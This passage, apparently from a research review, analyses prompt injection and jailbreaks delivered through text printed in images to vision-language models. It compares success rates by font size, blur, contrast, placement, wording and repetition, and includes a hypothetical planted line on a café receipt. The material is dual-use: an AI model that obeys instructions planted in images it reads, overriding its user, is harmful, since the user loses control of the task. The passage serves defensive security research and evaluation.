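All 18 gaps are negative, which agrees with Zhang and colleagues' results on different documents and mostly different models. But averaging over the three goals badly misrepresents some of the models. Qwen and Gemini had similar averages, obeying images 31% and 36% of the time. Yet Qwen appended the marker in only 5.01% of image trials and replaced the whole answer in 77.96%, while Gemini appended the marker in nearly half and almost never replaced the answer.

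Qwen obeyed most printed commands to replace its answer but few to append a marker, so a developer who tested only appended markers would conclude that using images had nearly solved the problem. Both goals are worth testing, because a replaced answer disrupts the user's task more, while an added line is easier to miss.

In the table, neither GPT-5-nano nor Claude Haiku 5.5 ever appended the marker when the command was in an image. When the command was in text, GPT-5-nano appended it in 78% of trials, while Claude Haiku 5.5 rarely did. Both models would pass a test that used only images, but if an application converted the images to text first, only GPT-5-nano would become much more vulnerable.

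Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite appears in both studies, with image rates of 46.4% on DirectInject and 47.27% for appended markers. The rates are close by coincidence, since the first is for tool calls with seven wordings to choose from and the second is for an extra line of text, averaged over two wordings.

Liu and colleagues also checked whether poor reading caused the gap. They selected the 46 documents for which Qwen's answers to the original question had scored perfectly in both text and image form without an attack. On these documents, Qwen appended the marker in 72.39% of text trials and 3.37% of image trials, almost the same gap as before. An inability to use the page at all therefore can't explain why Qwen didn't follow the command, though it might still have missed the line with the command on some pages.

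Qwen's low rate for appended markers also depends on layout. When the command appeared alone on a page, with slightly different wording, Qwen appended the requested text correctly in more than half of the image trials. In the same experiment, Qwen replaced its answer with an ordinary phrase about equally often in text (79.44%) and in images (80.56%). With a random string of letters and digits, the rates were 95.56% in text and 73.33% in images. Most of that gap came from image trials in which Qwen attempted the replacement but miscopied the string. If a study requires an exact copy of a random string, some of its modality gap will therefore come from copying errors.

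### Harmful requests

Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026), a team at Cisco, ran a similar comparison in *Reading Between the Pixels* using harmful prompts that a model ought to refuse. They gave four models 1,000 prompts from a public collection, both as text and as black print on a white square, and repeated the image test at twelve font sizes. The table gives each model's highest image rate.

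| Model | Text | Image, best font size | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.6% | 7.7% | −27.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.6% | 21.6% | −25.0 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 85.0% | 75.5% | −9.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 48.9% | 48.2% | −0.7 |

Balakrishnan and colleagues describe Mistral and Qwen as comparably vulnerable in both channels, which overstates the similarity for Mistral. Its rates differ by 9.5 points on 1,000 prompts, well beyond chance, even though choosing the best of twelve font sizes favours the images. Qwen's near tie is also imprecise, because its rate on the 20-pixel images fell from 48.2% to 43.4% when the researchers tested them again as the baseline for another experiment.

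These attacks are jailbreaks because the user's typed message tells the model to follow the instructions in the picture, although the team calls the attacks prompt injections. The scoring is also broad, since a judge model counted any answer with useful harmful information as a success, even if it included a warning.

In Cisco's summary of the work, Balakrishnan, Chang and colleagues attribute the low image rates of GPT-4o and Claude to stronger safety filtering. Another possible explanation is that all the prompts had been strengthened to get past refusals in text. Of these, 229 came from GCG, an automated method that searches for character strings that make a language model comply. GPT-4o complied with 76.4% of the GCG prompts as text and 4.9% as images, and they account for roughly half of the text prompts it complied with. A string tuned to the way a model splits typed text into tokens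 could easily lose its effect when the model receives it as an image, which would lower the image rate even if GPT-4o were no better at refusing images.

### Weaker refusals and weaker orders

Cisco's finding that models are less willing to obey instructions in images seems to contradict much of the earlier work on jailbreaks, in which images made models less safe. Lee and colleagues, for example, moved harmful requests from text into images and tested three open model families. The success rate rose by 6.99 points on average over several ways of presenting the original request, and by 11.60 points compared with text alone.

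Zhang and colleagues answer that refusing harmful content and following an instruction are distinct behaviours, and that both are weaker for images. A simple formula makes the point clearer. Let a be the share of trials in which the model treats the printed words as something it should do, and r the share of those in which it refuses because the request is harmful. Then

$$\text{ASR} = a(1-r).$$

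A hypothetical model treats typed instructions as tasks 90% of the time and refuses 90% of the harmful ones, so typed harmful requests succeed 9% of the time. It refuses only 80% of harmful requests in images. If the user asks it to follow the image, it still treats the instruction as a task 90% of the time, and the success rate doubles to 18%. If the same request is just a line on a receipt that the user wants totalled, the model might treat it as a task only 20% of the time, and the success rate is 4%. The model never refuses the harmless "marigold" line, so it follows it 90% of the time in text and 20% in the image. The same model can therefore produce both findings, depending on whether the user has asked it to follow the image.

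Liu and colleagues found that Qwen and Gemini obeyed many more append and reformat commands in page images when the user permitted them to, even though the images were unchanged.

The other half of the explanation, weaker refusal, holds for only some models. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (Chen, Dawoud and colleagues, 2026) tested 313 harmful requests as plain print in an image. GPT-4o complied with none of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 1%, Qwen3-VL-8B with 13%, Gemma-3-4B with 29% and GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking with 73%. The image may not explain all of GLM's compliance, because the paper identifies GLM as the one exception to its finding that harmful requests mostly failed without an attack image.

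More elaborate images worked on GPT-4o. Its rate rose from 1.3% for the bare typed request to 28.4% when Chen and colleagues split the request into parts and placed them in a grid among unrelated pictures. But this changes much more than the channel, since the model also has to put the request back together. Many published jailbreaks combine an image with such a disguise, so comparing them with a plain typed request can't isolate the effect of the image. When the words stay the same, images can make refusals weaker or stronger, depending on the model and on how the prompts were written. The results for planted instructions are more consistent, with every clear gap in Zhang and colleagues' and Liu and colleagues' main tests in the same direction.

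### Rendered pages and real receipts

All of these teams made their images with software. Zhang and colleagues' standard page is 900 pixels wide, with black type on a white background and about 65 characters per line. Cisco used a plain sans-serif font on a white square. Balakrishnan, Chang and colleagues caution that other fonts, layouts, colours and scenes could change the results. A photographed receipt, by contrast, may be creased, tilted, badly lit or partly out of focus.

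Poor legibility should usually reduce compliance. In Cisco's tests, heavy blur cut Claude's compliance rate from 18.0% to 0.7% (the next section covers the effects of legibility). But blur doesn't improve safety if it also hides content the user needs, such as a total.

The way software prepares an image for the model can matter as much as the photograph itself. In Lee and colleagues' test of factual passages, Qwen2.5-VL slightly favoured image evidence over text. When they changed only how it resized and divided the images, it strongly favoured text. A company that shrinks receipts before sending them to a model could therefore see a different gap between text and images than a company that sends the originals.

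A photograph also has no ready-made text version. Someone has to type out the receipt, or an OCR program has to transcribe it, and the transcript loses the layout and may add errors. Zhang and colleagues start with text and move it into a picture, so they exclude attacks that are already images from their claims. That exclusion covers the planted line on the café receipt, which is in the picture from the start. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate dropped from 98.2% with text to 55.4% with images, which is a reason not to convert such a receipt to text unnecessarily, but the image rate is still more than half on clean, easily readable pages.

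## Experiments varying size, placement, legibility and wording

These experiments always put the instruction in an image and vary its appearance or wording, unlike the earlier comparisons, which presented the same instruction as text and in an image. With the café receipt, a tester might set the "marigold" line in smaller type, move it to the margin, fade it or print it twice.

Any of these changes can affect obedience at more than one stage. The earlier formula for the success rate, a(1 − r), combined how often the model treats the printed words as something it should do (a) with how often it refuses (r). Adding ℓ, the share of trials in which it can read the line at all, gives

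$$\text{ASR} = \ell\,a\,(1-r).$$

Tiny type is harder to read, which lowers ℓ. A line in the margin may be as readable as one under the total but seem less relevant to the model, which lowers a. Most of these experiments record only whether the model obeyed, so they can't directly separate the effect on ℓ from the effect on a.

The studies also differ in what the user asks. Balakrishnan and colleagues had the user tell the model to follow the picture, so the printed instruction didn't conflict with the user's. *Image-based Prompt Injection* sent the picture with no user message. In the other experiments with printed instructions, the user asked an ordinary question, which is closer to the receipt. Success rates aren't comparable across these designs, but we can still check whether a change in the print moves them in the same direction.

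### Size

Balakrishnan and colleagues printed their 1,000 harmful requests at twelve sizes on a square image 1,024 pixels wide. The table gives the success rates for six of the sizes.

| Font size | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mistral-Large-3 | Qwen3-VL-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 pixels | 0.3% | 1.2% | 15.0% | 23.9% |
| 8 pixels | 3.5% | 10.5% | 67.9% | 40.8% |
| 10 pixels | 6.4% | 21.6% | 73.5% | 43.1% |
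| 12 pixels | 7.0% | 18.8% | 75.5% | 42.7% |
| 20 pixels | 7.7% | 16.4% | 73.8% | 48.2% |
| 28 pixels | 5.7% | 18.0% | 74.5% | 46.0% |

All four models complied far more often at 10 pixels than at 6, but increasing the size further made little difference. Some of the remaining variation is chance. When the team repeated the 20-pixel test, GPT-4o's compliance rate was 6.0% instead of 7.7%, and Claude's was 18.0% instead of 16.4%. The models also differed at small sizes. At 8 pixels, Mistral complied at about 90% of its highest rate, while Claude complied at about half of its highest rate.

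*Image-based Prompt Injection* reports a similar rise for GPT-4-turbo, an older OpenAI model, with purple text on everyday photographs. Out of 800 attempts at each size, none succeeded at a font scale of 0.10, 8 at 0.15, 80 at 0.20, 214 at 0.25 and 303 at 0.30. The success rate was still climbing at 0.30, the largest size in this test, though the paper treats 0.30 as a threshold below which the attack becomes unreliable. The rate probably keeps rising well above 0.30, because the same eight wordings had averaged about 95% in an earlier test, where the text started at a scale of 1.0 and shrank only if it didn't fit. The font scale is a relative setting, so it can't be compared with Cisco's pixel sizes.

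Size still mattered when the model had a real question to answer. Liu and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL-8B page images at three widths (704, 876 and 1,280 pixels) and three font sizes (20, 26 and 32). On pages of medium width, increasing the font size from 20 to 32 made the model more likely to obey the command to replace its answer, by more than 25 percentage points. Widening the page from 704 to 1,280 pixels at the medium font size had a similarly large effect. Larger type added less on high-resolution pages, as one would expect if both changes work by giving the model more pixels per letter.

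Coarse images also made Qwen worse at answering questions about documents that contained no attack. Its score, based on word overlap with the correct answers, was 48.72 at the default setting and 42.21 at the coarsest. Shrinking receipts to suppress planted lines would therefore also make Qwen's ordinary answers less accurate.

The clearest exception to the effect of size comes from newer commercial models. *Repeat-After-Me* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a line of text added to an image could make a model call a tool while the user asked about something else. An automated search had refined the wording (a later section covers such searches). At 8 pixels, the attack worked in 5% of cases on GPT-5.5 and 7% on Claude Opus 4.7. At 24 pixels, the rates were 39% and 32%, and both were 47% at the default size, which fits the sentence onto a single line. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed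 the instruction in 76% of cases at 8 pixels, and its rate did not rise or fall steadily as the type grew.

This comparison may be biased toward the default size. If Chen and colleagues reused wordings that the search had selected because they worked at the default size, the rates at other sizes would tend to be lower even if size itself had no effect. That could explain some of the gap between 24 pixels and the default, but probably not a drop to 5% or 7%.

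Some models don't follow printed instructions at any text size. *Exploring Typographic Visual Prompts Injection Threats in Cross-Modality Generation Models* (Cheng, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) introduced the TVPI dataset, which includes photographs with instructions printed on them. The user asked about the category, colour, number or size of objects, while the printed instruction told the model to reply with a single word, such as "sorry". An attack counted as successful only if the reply matched that word exactly.

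Increasing the type size from 8 to 20 points raised the attack's success rate from 52.3% to 90.5% for Qwen2.5-VL-72B and from 2.0% to 68.8% for LLaVA-v1.6-72B, both open models. But six of the twelve open models followed the instruction less than 2% of the time at every size, opacity and position. The smaller models were often good at transcribing the instruction, so their low rates more likely reflect a low chance of complying with it once read (a) than a low chance of reading it (ℓ). The exact-match rule also misses cases in which a model answered the question and added the attacker's word.

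### Blur, noise and rotation

To test damaged images, Balakrishnan and colleagues altered the 20-pixel versions of their requests.

| Image | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mistral-Large-3 | Qwen3-VL-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 6.0% | 18.0% | 74.5% | 43.4% |
| Random noise | 5.1% | 16.6% | 74.4% | 41.8% |
| Moderate blur | 5.5% | 14.9% | 73.5% | 38.3% |
| Heavy blur | 2.7% | 0.7% | 26.7% | 25.2% |
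| Blur, noise and low contrast | 3.0% | 3.2% | 44.6% | 28.7% |
| Rotated 30° | 6.1% | 8.3% | 37.7% | 24.9% |
| Rotated 90° | 4.8% | 9.2% | 39.9% | 18.2% |

Noise and moderate blur had small effects, while heavy blur reduced compliance in all four models. Mistral still complied with more than a quarter of the heavily blurred requests, so a model may follow an instruction in a photograph that looks unreadable to a person.

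The researchers describe GPT-4o and Claude as relatively stable under rotation. That is a poor description of Claude, whose rate fell by 54% when the image turned through 30°, compared with 49% for Mistral. In percentage points Claude's drop looks smaller only because it started from a lower rate. GPT-4o's rate hardly changed, but with a starting rate of 6.0% there wasn't much room for it to fall. (The angle and distance of a camera come up again in the trials with agents.)

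### Contrast, opacity and colour

In the same experiment, halving the contrast changed the four rates by about 3 points at most, and white text on black worked about as well as black on white. Black print on a white page has more contrast than reading requires, so it is still easy to read at half the contrast.

Chen and colleagues reduced the contrast much further by changing the background of the planted line in steps from solid black to nearly the colour of the page. The success rate fell from 47% to 0% for both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with Claude reaching 0% by the halfway point. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it fell only from 85% to 77%. A black background also makes a line look like a banner, so the drop for GPT-5.5 and Claude might partly come from the line looking less important.

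Opacity had a similar effect on the open models that obeyed printed instructions. In Cheng and colleagues' TVPI tests, Qwen2.5-VL-72B obeyed instructions in 49.0% of cases at 25% opacity and 90.3% at full opacity. For LLaVA-v1.6-72B, the rates were 24.7% and 68.8%.

*Image-based Prompt Injection* tested text that blended into photographs. GPT-4-turbo followed the instructions in 18% of cases when all the letters had the average colour of the area behind them, and in 64% when the letters were slightly brighter than that average. When each pixel of the text took its colour from the pixel behind it, the rate never exceeded 10%. The model had no competing request in any of these tests, so most of the failures probably occurred because it couldn't read the text.

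There is little evidence that hue matters apart from contrast. *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions* (Cheng, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) tested 24 colours, five sizes, several opacities and sixteen positions on two open models, LLaVA and InstructBLIP. More visible text distracted the models more, but the text was misleading labels, not instructions. The 2025 TVPI tests varied colour only to see whether models could read nearly invisible instructions, such as almost-black letters on black. Most could, so a model could read a line on a receipt that a person would miss.

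### Position

The three commercial models all obeyed most often when Chen and colleagues put the line at the top of the image.

| Place of the line | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 85% | 47% | 47% |
| Centre | 63% | 18% | 0% |
| Right | 45% | 7% | 6% |
| Left | 36% | 1% | 14% |

Such big differences for the same print suggest that legibility isn't the only factor. But the top was also the default position in the search for wordings, so it may have the same advantage as the default size. Moving the line may also make it run over the document's own text in the middle of a page, or leave it less space at the side. The ranking of the other positions varied by model, with the centre second-best for Claude and worst for GPT-5.5.

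The most effective position also differed between open models. Cheng and colleagues compared four positions, labelled A1 to A4. LLaVA-v1.6-72B complied most often at A4 (68.8%) and least often at A1 (35.0%), while Ovis-v2-34B complied most often at A2 (38.4%) and least often at A4 (14.3%). Matching figures in the published results imply that the size and opacity tests used A4, so those tests probably understate how readily Ovis-v2-34B complies.

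*Image-based Prompt Injection* recommends two areas of a photograph for placing instructions, but it bases this on the researchers' experience and gives no success rates by position. The recommendation is therefore weak evidence even for GPT-4-turbo.

### Wording and distance from the relevant passage

An instruction can refer to the user's task. On the café receipt, it could mention the total, since an attacker can easily guess that the user will ask about it. Liu and colleagues tested this with three versions of a command to replace Qwen3-VL-8B's answer. The first was generic, the second repeated the user's question, and the third repeated the question and quoted the beginning of each passage containing the evidence for the answer.

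Repeating the question worked best for both kinds of question in the test, whether the document was text or an image, raising the success rate by 18 to 30 points over the generic version. Adding the quotations made no difference in text, but in images the version with quotations did worse than the generic one. Qwen obeyed the version with quotations more often in images when it was placed further from the passages it quoted.

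One possible explanation is that a command full of quotations looks like part of the document when it sits next to the passages it quotes. But the version with quotations is also longer, so the model has to read more text before it can work out what to do. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, and it covers only one small model.

Naming what is in the picture also seemed to help. In *Image-based Prompt Injection*, GPT-4-turbo followed one wording in 41% of cases, and in 64% when a short phrase before it told the model to ignore the objects in the photograph. The colour, brightness and position stayed the same. The user asked no question, so the phrase only had to override the model's tendency to describe a picture when it receives nothing else.

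The reply that an instruction requires can affect compliance as much as how the request is made. Cheng and colleagues changed only the required reply in their instruction. GPT-4o obeyed in 60.0% of cases when the reply was "sorry" and 76.5% when it was "unknown", but in 15.0% when it was "murder" and 0.5% when it was "suicide". Claude 3.5 Sonnet obeyed in 66.5% of cases for "sorry" and 1.5% for "suicide", while Qwen2.5-VL-72B obeyed in at least 79.5% for every word tested. The drops look like the effect of refusals, the r in the formula. A test with an alarming target word could therefore make GPT-4o appear almost immune to instructions that it often obeys when the word is harmless.

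When the researchers removed the instruction and left only the target word on the picture, the word had little effect. The models were therefore responding to the instruction to say the word, not just repeating text from the picture.

### Repetition

Liu and colleagues also printed the same command more than once. When the command was to reformat the answer, adding a second copy next to the first raised Qwen's compliance by 24.44 points. Four copies worked about equally well whether they were together or spread through the document. But repeating a command to append a marker made little difference, even with the same kind of user question and model.

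*Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models* (Zhu, 2025) tested repetition with barely visible text. LLaVA-NeXT-72B, an open model that is now several generations old, had to choose the breed of a cat or dog from four options, and the text told it to give a particular wrong answer. The letters could differ from the background by at most 8, 16 or 32 brightness levels out of 255. The table shows how often the model gave the attacker's answer at type size 20.

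| Largest change in brightness | One copy | Four copies | Eight copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 levels | 25.4% | 35.2% | 37.0% |
| 16 levels | 48.6% | 65.4% | 64.2% |
| 32 levels | 65.6% | 75.6% | 74.6% |

Increasing the number of copies from one to four helped at every level, but going to eight added almost nothing. Zhu suggests that too many copies can interfere with one another, but the declines in the table are about a percentage point on 500 images and could be due to chance.

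Repetition probably worked differently in the two studies. With text this faint, extra copies give the model more chances to find one it can read, so they should mainly raise ℓ. Liu's pages had ordinary print, so the second copy is more likely to have worked as emphasis.

Faint text also changes the effect of size. At 8 levels, the success rate for a single copy was 4.8% at size 10, 26.6% at size 30 and 17.4% at size 50. Zhu attributes the drop at size 50 to larger letters needing a larger area of even colour, which many photographs don't have. A dark line on a white receipt doesn't have this problem, so the drop doesn't show that large print is generally less effective.

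### What embedding distance adds

Balakrishnan and colleagues looked for a single measurement that could predict when a printed request would work. An embedding model turns a text or a picture into a vector, placing items with similar content close together. The team embedded each request twice, once as typed text and once as an image, and scaled both vectors to length one. If v and w are the scaled vectors for the text and the image, the distance is the length of the difference between them:

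$$d=\lVert v-w\rVert.$$

With the embedding model JinaCLIP, the average distance between the embeddings of the picture and the typed words fell from 1.265 at 6 pixels to 1.090 at 28 pixels. A distance of 0 would mean that the model represents the two identically, and vectors at right angles are about 1.41 apart.

The researchers then correlated distance with success across the font sizes. A correlation r of −1 would mean that success falls in a perfect straight line as distance grows, and 0 would mean no straight-line relationship. The values ranged from −0.71 to −0.93 across the four target models and two embedding models. These correlations are strong, but each is based on only twelve points, one average for each font size, so they don't establish that distance can predict which individual request will succeed.

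The correlations also depend heavily on the two smallest sizes. Recalculating them from the published averages without the 6- and 8-pixel results gives JinaCLIP values of about +0.21 for GPT-4o, +0.80 for Claude, −0.13 for Mistral and −0.57 for Qwen. The other embedding model's values also weaken, to between +0.46 and −0.59. Once the print is large enough to read, a shorter distance is no longer reliably associated with more success, and for Claude the relationship reverses.

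The damaged images give another reason to doubt that a shorter distance means more compliance. The 30° rotation produced a slightly shorter distance than moderate blur (1.150 versus 1.162), yet Mistral complied with 37.7% of the rotated requests and 73.5% of the blurred ones. Noise made the distance shorter than it was for the unaltered image, but no model complied more often. Shorter distances didn't go with more compliance across types of request either. At 20 pixels, GPT-4o complied with none of the requests made with one jailbreak method, which had an average distance of 1.07. It complied with 38.4% of those made with another method, which had a greater average distance of 1.12.

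On this evidence, embedding distance captures little beyond whether text is readable, and readable text works better than unreadable text. It might still be useful as an automatic legibility check that takes little compute.

In a follow-up, *One Perturbation, Two Failure Modes*, Balakrishnan and Mendapara (2026) tested whether reducing the embedding distance between an image and the typed text causes attacks to succeed more often. They took degraded images of harmful requests and made small pixel changes that brought the images closer to the typed text in four embedding models. They sorted the failures into refusals, cases where the model couldn't read the text, and other errors.

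The changes raised ℓ considerably for GPT-4o on 6-pixel print, but it refused most of the newly readable requests. Before the changes, it couldn't read 35 of 50 images and refused 10. Afterwards, it couldn't read 10 and refused 28, and only one attack succeeded. On heavily blurred images, the changes reduced Claude Sonnet 4.5's empty replies, which the researchers attribute to unreadable images, from 39 to 14, and 14 of the 50 attacks succeeded.

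Balakrishnan and Mendapara argue that the changes can also weaken refusals directly. When images were rotated by 90°, Claude's refusals fell from 27 to 19 and successful attacks on it rose from 0 to 11. But the researchers had chosen the 50 images because they failed on both GPT-4o and Claude, so a few would probably have succeeded on a second attempt anyway. A comparison with random pixel changes of the same size would have made the argument much stronger. In some conditions the changes had the opposite effect. With blur, noise and low contrast, the attack success rate on Mistral fell from 86% to 74%, and its refusals rose from 1 to 7.

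### Which effects carry over between models

Legibility had the most consistent effect. Very small or very faint print sharply reduced compliance in most models that complied at all, whether the user asked for something else, told the model to follow the picture or said nothing. Gemini 3.1 Pro is the main exception, and it may be able to read even smaller and fainter print than the tests used. Once the text was easy to read, making it larger increased compliance little in several models, though Chen and colleagues found that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 kept becoming more successful as type size rose to 20 pixels.

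Repeating the instruction helped in both studies that varied repetition, but it made almost no difference for one of the two commands in Liu's test. Mentioning the user's question gave a large advantage, but that result comes only from Qwen3-VL-8B. The effects of position and rotation differ so much between models that a result for one model is a poor guide to another.

Compliance often depended more on the model than on how the text was printed. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed in at least 36% of cases under every size, contrast and position that Chen and colleagues tried, while some of those settings reduced compliance to zero for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. A developer who tests a model only with small or faint text could easily mistake a failure to read the instruction for resistance to it, so the test should also include large, clear text in several positions.

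## Tests separating reading, obeying and warning

A model that answers only "14.60" may have missed the "marigold" line, read it as ordinary receipt text, or recognised it as an attempt to steer the answer without telling the user. A model that missed the line may start obeying such instructions when the user buys a better camera. If it recognised the attack, it could have warned the user.

Testers can separate reading, obeying and warning by keeping the printed instruction the same and changing what the user asks or allows, or by making the instruction more openly hostile.

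| Why the model didn't obey | Asked to transcribe the line | Allowed to follow the line | Line made more openly hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| It missed the text | Fails | Still doesn't follow it | No change |
| It read the text as data | Succeeds | Follows it | Little change |
| It recognised an attack | Succeeds, unless it refuses | May follow it or refuse | Obeys less often |

These are only expectations, and one model can miss the line on some pages and disregard it on others.

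### Transcribing, identifying and obeying

Liu and colleagues gave three of their models three tasks on the same 90 documents. In the first, the model had to copy the planted passage word for word, and obeying the command counted as a failure. In the second, it had to choose which of four operations the passage requested and return the exact words the attacker wanted in the answer. The third was the ordinary attack from their main comparison. The arrows run from the result with typed documents to the result with page images.

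| Model and command | Transcribed | Identified | Obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, append | 51.11% → 91.11% | 100.00% → 91.11% | 91.11% → 37.78% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, reformat | 48.89% → 97.78% | 95.56% → 93.33% | 97.78% → 57.78% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, replace | 98.89% → 95.56% | 98.89% → 98.89% | 26.67% → 0.00% |
| GPT-5-nano, append | 77.46% → 51.75% | 100.00% → 64.44% | 82.22% → 0.00% |
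| GPT-5-nano, reformat | 80.00% → 54.44% | 90.79% → 55.40% | 64.44% → 0.00% |
| GPT-5-nano, replace | 83.25% → 36.58% | 100.00% → 85.56% | 30.00% → 2.22% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, append | 2.22% → 66.86% | 8.89% → 6.67% | 73.17% → 0.00% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, reformat | 0.00% → 71.97% | 37.78% → 24.44% | 68.89% → 2.22% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, replace | 1.11% → 75.56% | 68.89% → 48.89% | 96.67% → 76.67% |

Gemini could read nearly all of the commands in images. It transcribed 91.11% of the append commands but obeyed only 37.78%. So on at least 53% of the pages, it could transcribe the command but did not obey it. For commands to reformat the answer, the corresponding figure is at least 40%. GPT-5-nano transcribed about half of the append and reformat commands in images and obeyed none of them.

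Qwen also obeyed only 0.00% of the append commands and 3.70% of the reformat commands that it had transcribed from images. But it replaced its answer on 76.67% of the pages, so it was not treating everything in the image as data. When the command had a page to itself, Qwen more often both transcribed and obeyed it, and how often it obeyed did not differ significantly between text and images. Under that layout, Gemini and GPT-5-nano still transcribed many commands without obeying them.

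Liu and colleagues also tested whether the attacker's marker had an effect by itself. When they rewrote the append and reformat commands as neutral descriptions that still contained the marker, Qwen never carried out either operation, in text or in images, so it had earlier been responding to the command and not just repeating an unusual string.

### Why a failed transcription is ambiguous

Qwen transcribed only 1.11% of the typed commands that told it to replace its answer. In 89 of 90 cases, it obeyed the command when the user had asked for a copy of it. Poor image recognition can't explain the low reading score, since the commands arrived as ordinary text. Qwen's tendency to obey them also explains why, oddly, it seems to read images far better than text.

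GPT-5-nano's low scores have a different cause. It transcribed 36.58% of the replace commands in images, but for 85.56% it named the operation and gave the exact phrase the attacker wanted. So on roughly half of the pages, it read the important part of the command without producing an acceptable copy. It may have miscopied the passage or declined to repeat it, and the scores don't show which.

The identification test has the same weakness. Qwen identified 8.89% of the typed append commands but obeyed 73.17% of them, so it must often have understood commands well enough to carry them out even when it failed to identify them. Failing either test is therefore weak evidence that a model can't read the line, though passing is good evidence that it can.

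A perfect transcription shows only that a model can read a passage when directed to it. A person checking the total on a receipt might not notice the line below it, even though they could read it aloud if asked. Two further experiments come closer to testing how a model behaves when the user asks about something else.

### The same words as OCR text

Liu and colleagues tested whether Qwen ignored commands in images mainly because the print was illegible. They replaced each page image with an OCR transcript of the page, including any reading errors. If illegible print were the main reason, Qwen should also have ignored the commands in the transcripts. On the 89 documents with a usable score in every condition, Qwen obeyed the append and reformat commands in 70.96% of cases with the original text, 41.80% with the OCR text and 1.11% with the images.

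The OCR errors made a difference, but a transcript full of them still produced far more obedience than the picture. Correcting the errors inside the command raised the rate at which Qwen reproduced the attacker's string exactly by 14.44 points, but raised its rate of obedience by only 3.33 points, which could be chance. Garbled wording in the command therefore explains little of the drop from 70.96% to 41.80%. Errors elsewhere in the document or lost layout might explain more, but the experiment doesn't test that.

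An OCR transcript shows that the words can be read from the image, but not that Qwen read them while answering the user's question. Still, Qwen's transcription scores for the same two commands were 67% and 72%. Together, the transcript and these scores make illegibility a poor explanation for a rate of 1.11%.

### Permission from the user

In the permission test, the page stays the same and only the user's typed message changes. In one version the user forbids the model to perform the operation requested on the page, and in the other the user allows it. Neither message names the operation, so the model has to read it from the page.

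When the user permitted it to follow commands in the document, Gemini carried out every append and reformat command, in both text and images. When the user prohibited it, Gemini rarely followed the commands in images. Both messages alert the model to a command in the document, so the permission can't have worked merely by drawing attention to it. Gemini could evidently read the commands on all of these pages, and whether it acted on them depended on what the user had said.

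Permission also made Qwen considerably more likely to obey commands in images. It could make little difference with typed documents, because Qwen obeyed nearly all of those commands even when the user had forbidden it. It is therefore hard to attribute Qwen's low rates of obedience to images to respect for the user's authority, since that would have led it to ignore the typed commands too.

GPT-5-nano fits the simple explanation least well. With the user's permission, it followed nearly 100% of the instructions given as text but a far smaller share of those in images. It probably failed to read some of the image instructions, since it had transcribed only about half of the append and reformat commands. It may also tend not to act on instructions in images even when the user consents. If so, the zeros in its attack results partly reflect a general failure to follow instructions in images.

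### The earlier view that better models obey more

In 2024, poor reading was a much more plausible explanation. Kimura, Tanaka and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models against Goal Hijacking*, added a white margin above 500 images and printed an order there to drop the user's task and do another. An attack counted as successful only if the model did the new task alone and did it correctly. The success rate was 15.8% for GPT-4V, 6.6% for Google's Gemini, and between 0.6% and 1.8% for three open models (LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP and BLIP-2).

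The researchers then measured how well each model answered questions about text in images of book covers. Reading accuracy and attack success had a correlation of 0.861. They concluded that this kind of attack needs a model that is good at both reading and following instructions, and that GPT-4V and Gemini were better at both than the other models.

The correlation is uncertain because it comes from only five models. By the usual approximation, its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.09 to 0.99, so the data are consistent with almost any positive relationship and, just barely, with none. In the same results, GPT-4V could read the printed orders accurately but followed them less often than the same orders typed, a hint that reading ability isn't the only factor.

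Zhu reached a similar conclusion in 2025 with a picture of a tiger. One printed instruction asked for a greeting instead of a description, and a harder one asked the model to act as if the tiger were a cat. As a control, Zhu asked each model what text was in the picture. Every model passed this control, including PaliGemma with 3 billion parameters and versions of LLaVA with 8, 13 and 32 billion, but none of these smaller models obeyed either instruction. LLaVA with 72 billion parameters and Qwen-VL-Max gave the greeting, and only GPT-4 and GPT-4o obeyed both instructions.

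Zhu's control rules out illegible print as the reason for the smaller models' failures. But the results are passes and failures without rates, and the models differed in training as well as size, so the results can't establish that obedience keeps rising as models improve. They do support the claim that a model needs some skill at following instructions before a printed line can hijack it.

### What happened with stronger models

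By 2026, obedience to instructions in images had not kept rising in every model. In the DirectInject tests, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 never obeyed such an instruction, while two other strong models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3, did so in more than half of the cases. Reading ability can't explain such differences once all models read almost perfectly.

In *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026) found a similar change between two generations of OpenAI models. They built agents that turn a user's request into a plan, for instance to edit a photograph or move an object in a room, and overlaid text on the image. Some of the text was misleading, such as an order to make a different edit, and some was meant to be helpful, such as a notice that a picture is copyrighted and may not be changed without permission. They counted an injection as successful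 if the agent's plan was closer to one that followed the overlaid text than to one that followed the user's request.

Most of the seven models could detect more than 80% of the overlaid text. The table gives their success rates without any defence.

| Model | Followed misleading text | Followed helpful text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.0% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5 | 0.0% | 3.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.5% | 45.3% |
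| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.5% | 9.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 3.0% | 5.0% |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 0.0% | 3.0% |

GPT-5 read the text well but ignored nearly all of it, whether helpful or misleading. A test with only misleading text would have ranked it joint first with DeepSeek, an older and much weaker model. GPT-4o followed the helpful notices far more often, but a few more attacks succeeded against it. It seems to have distinguished between the two kinds of text, which neither GPT-5 nor DeepSeek did to any useful extent.

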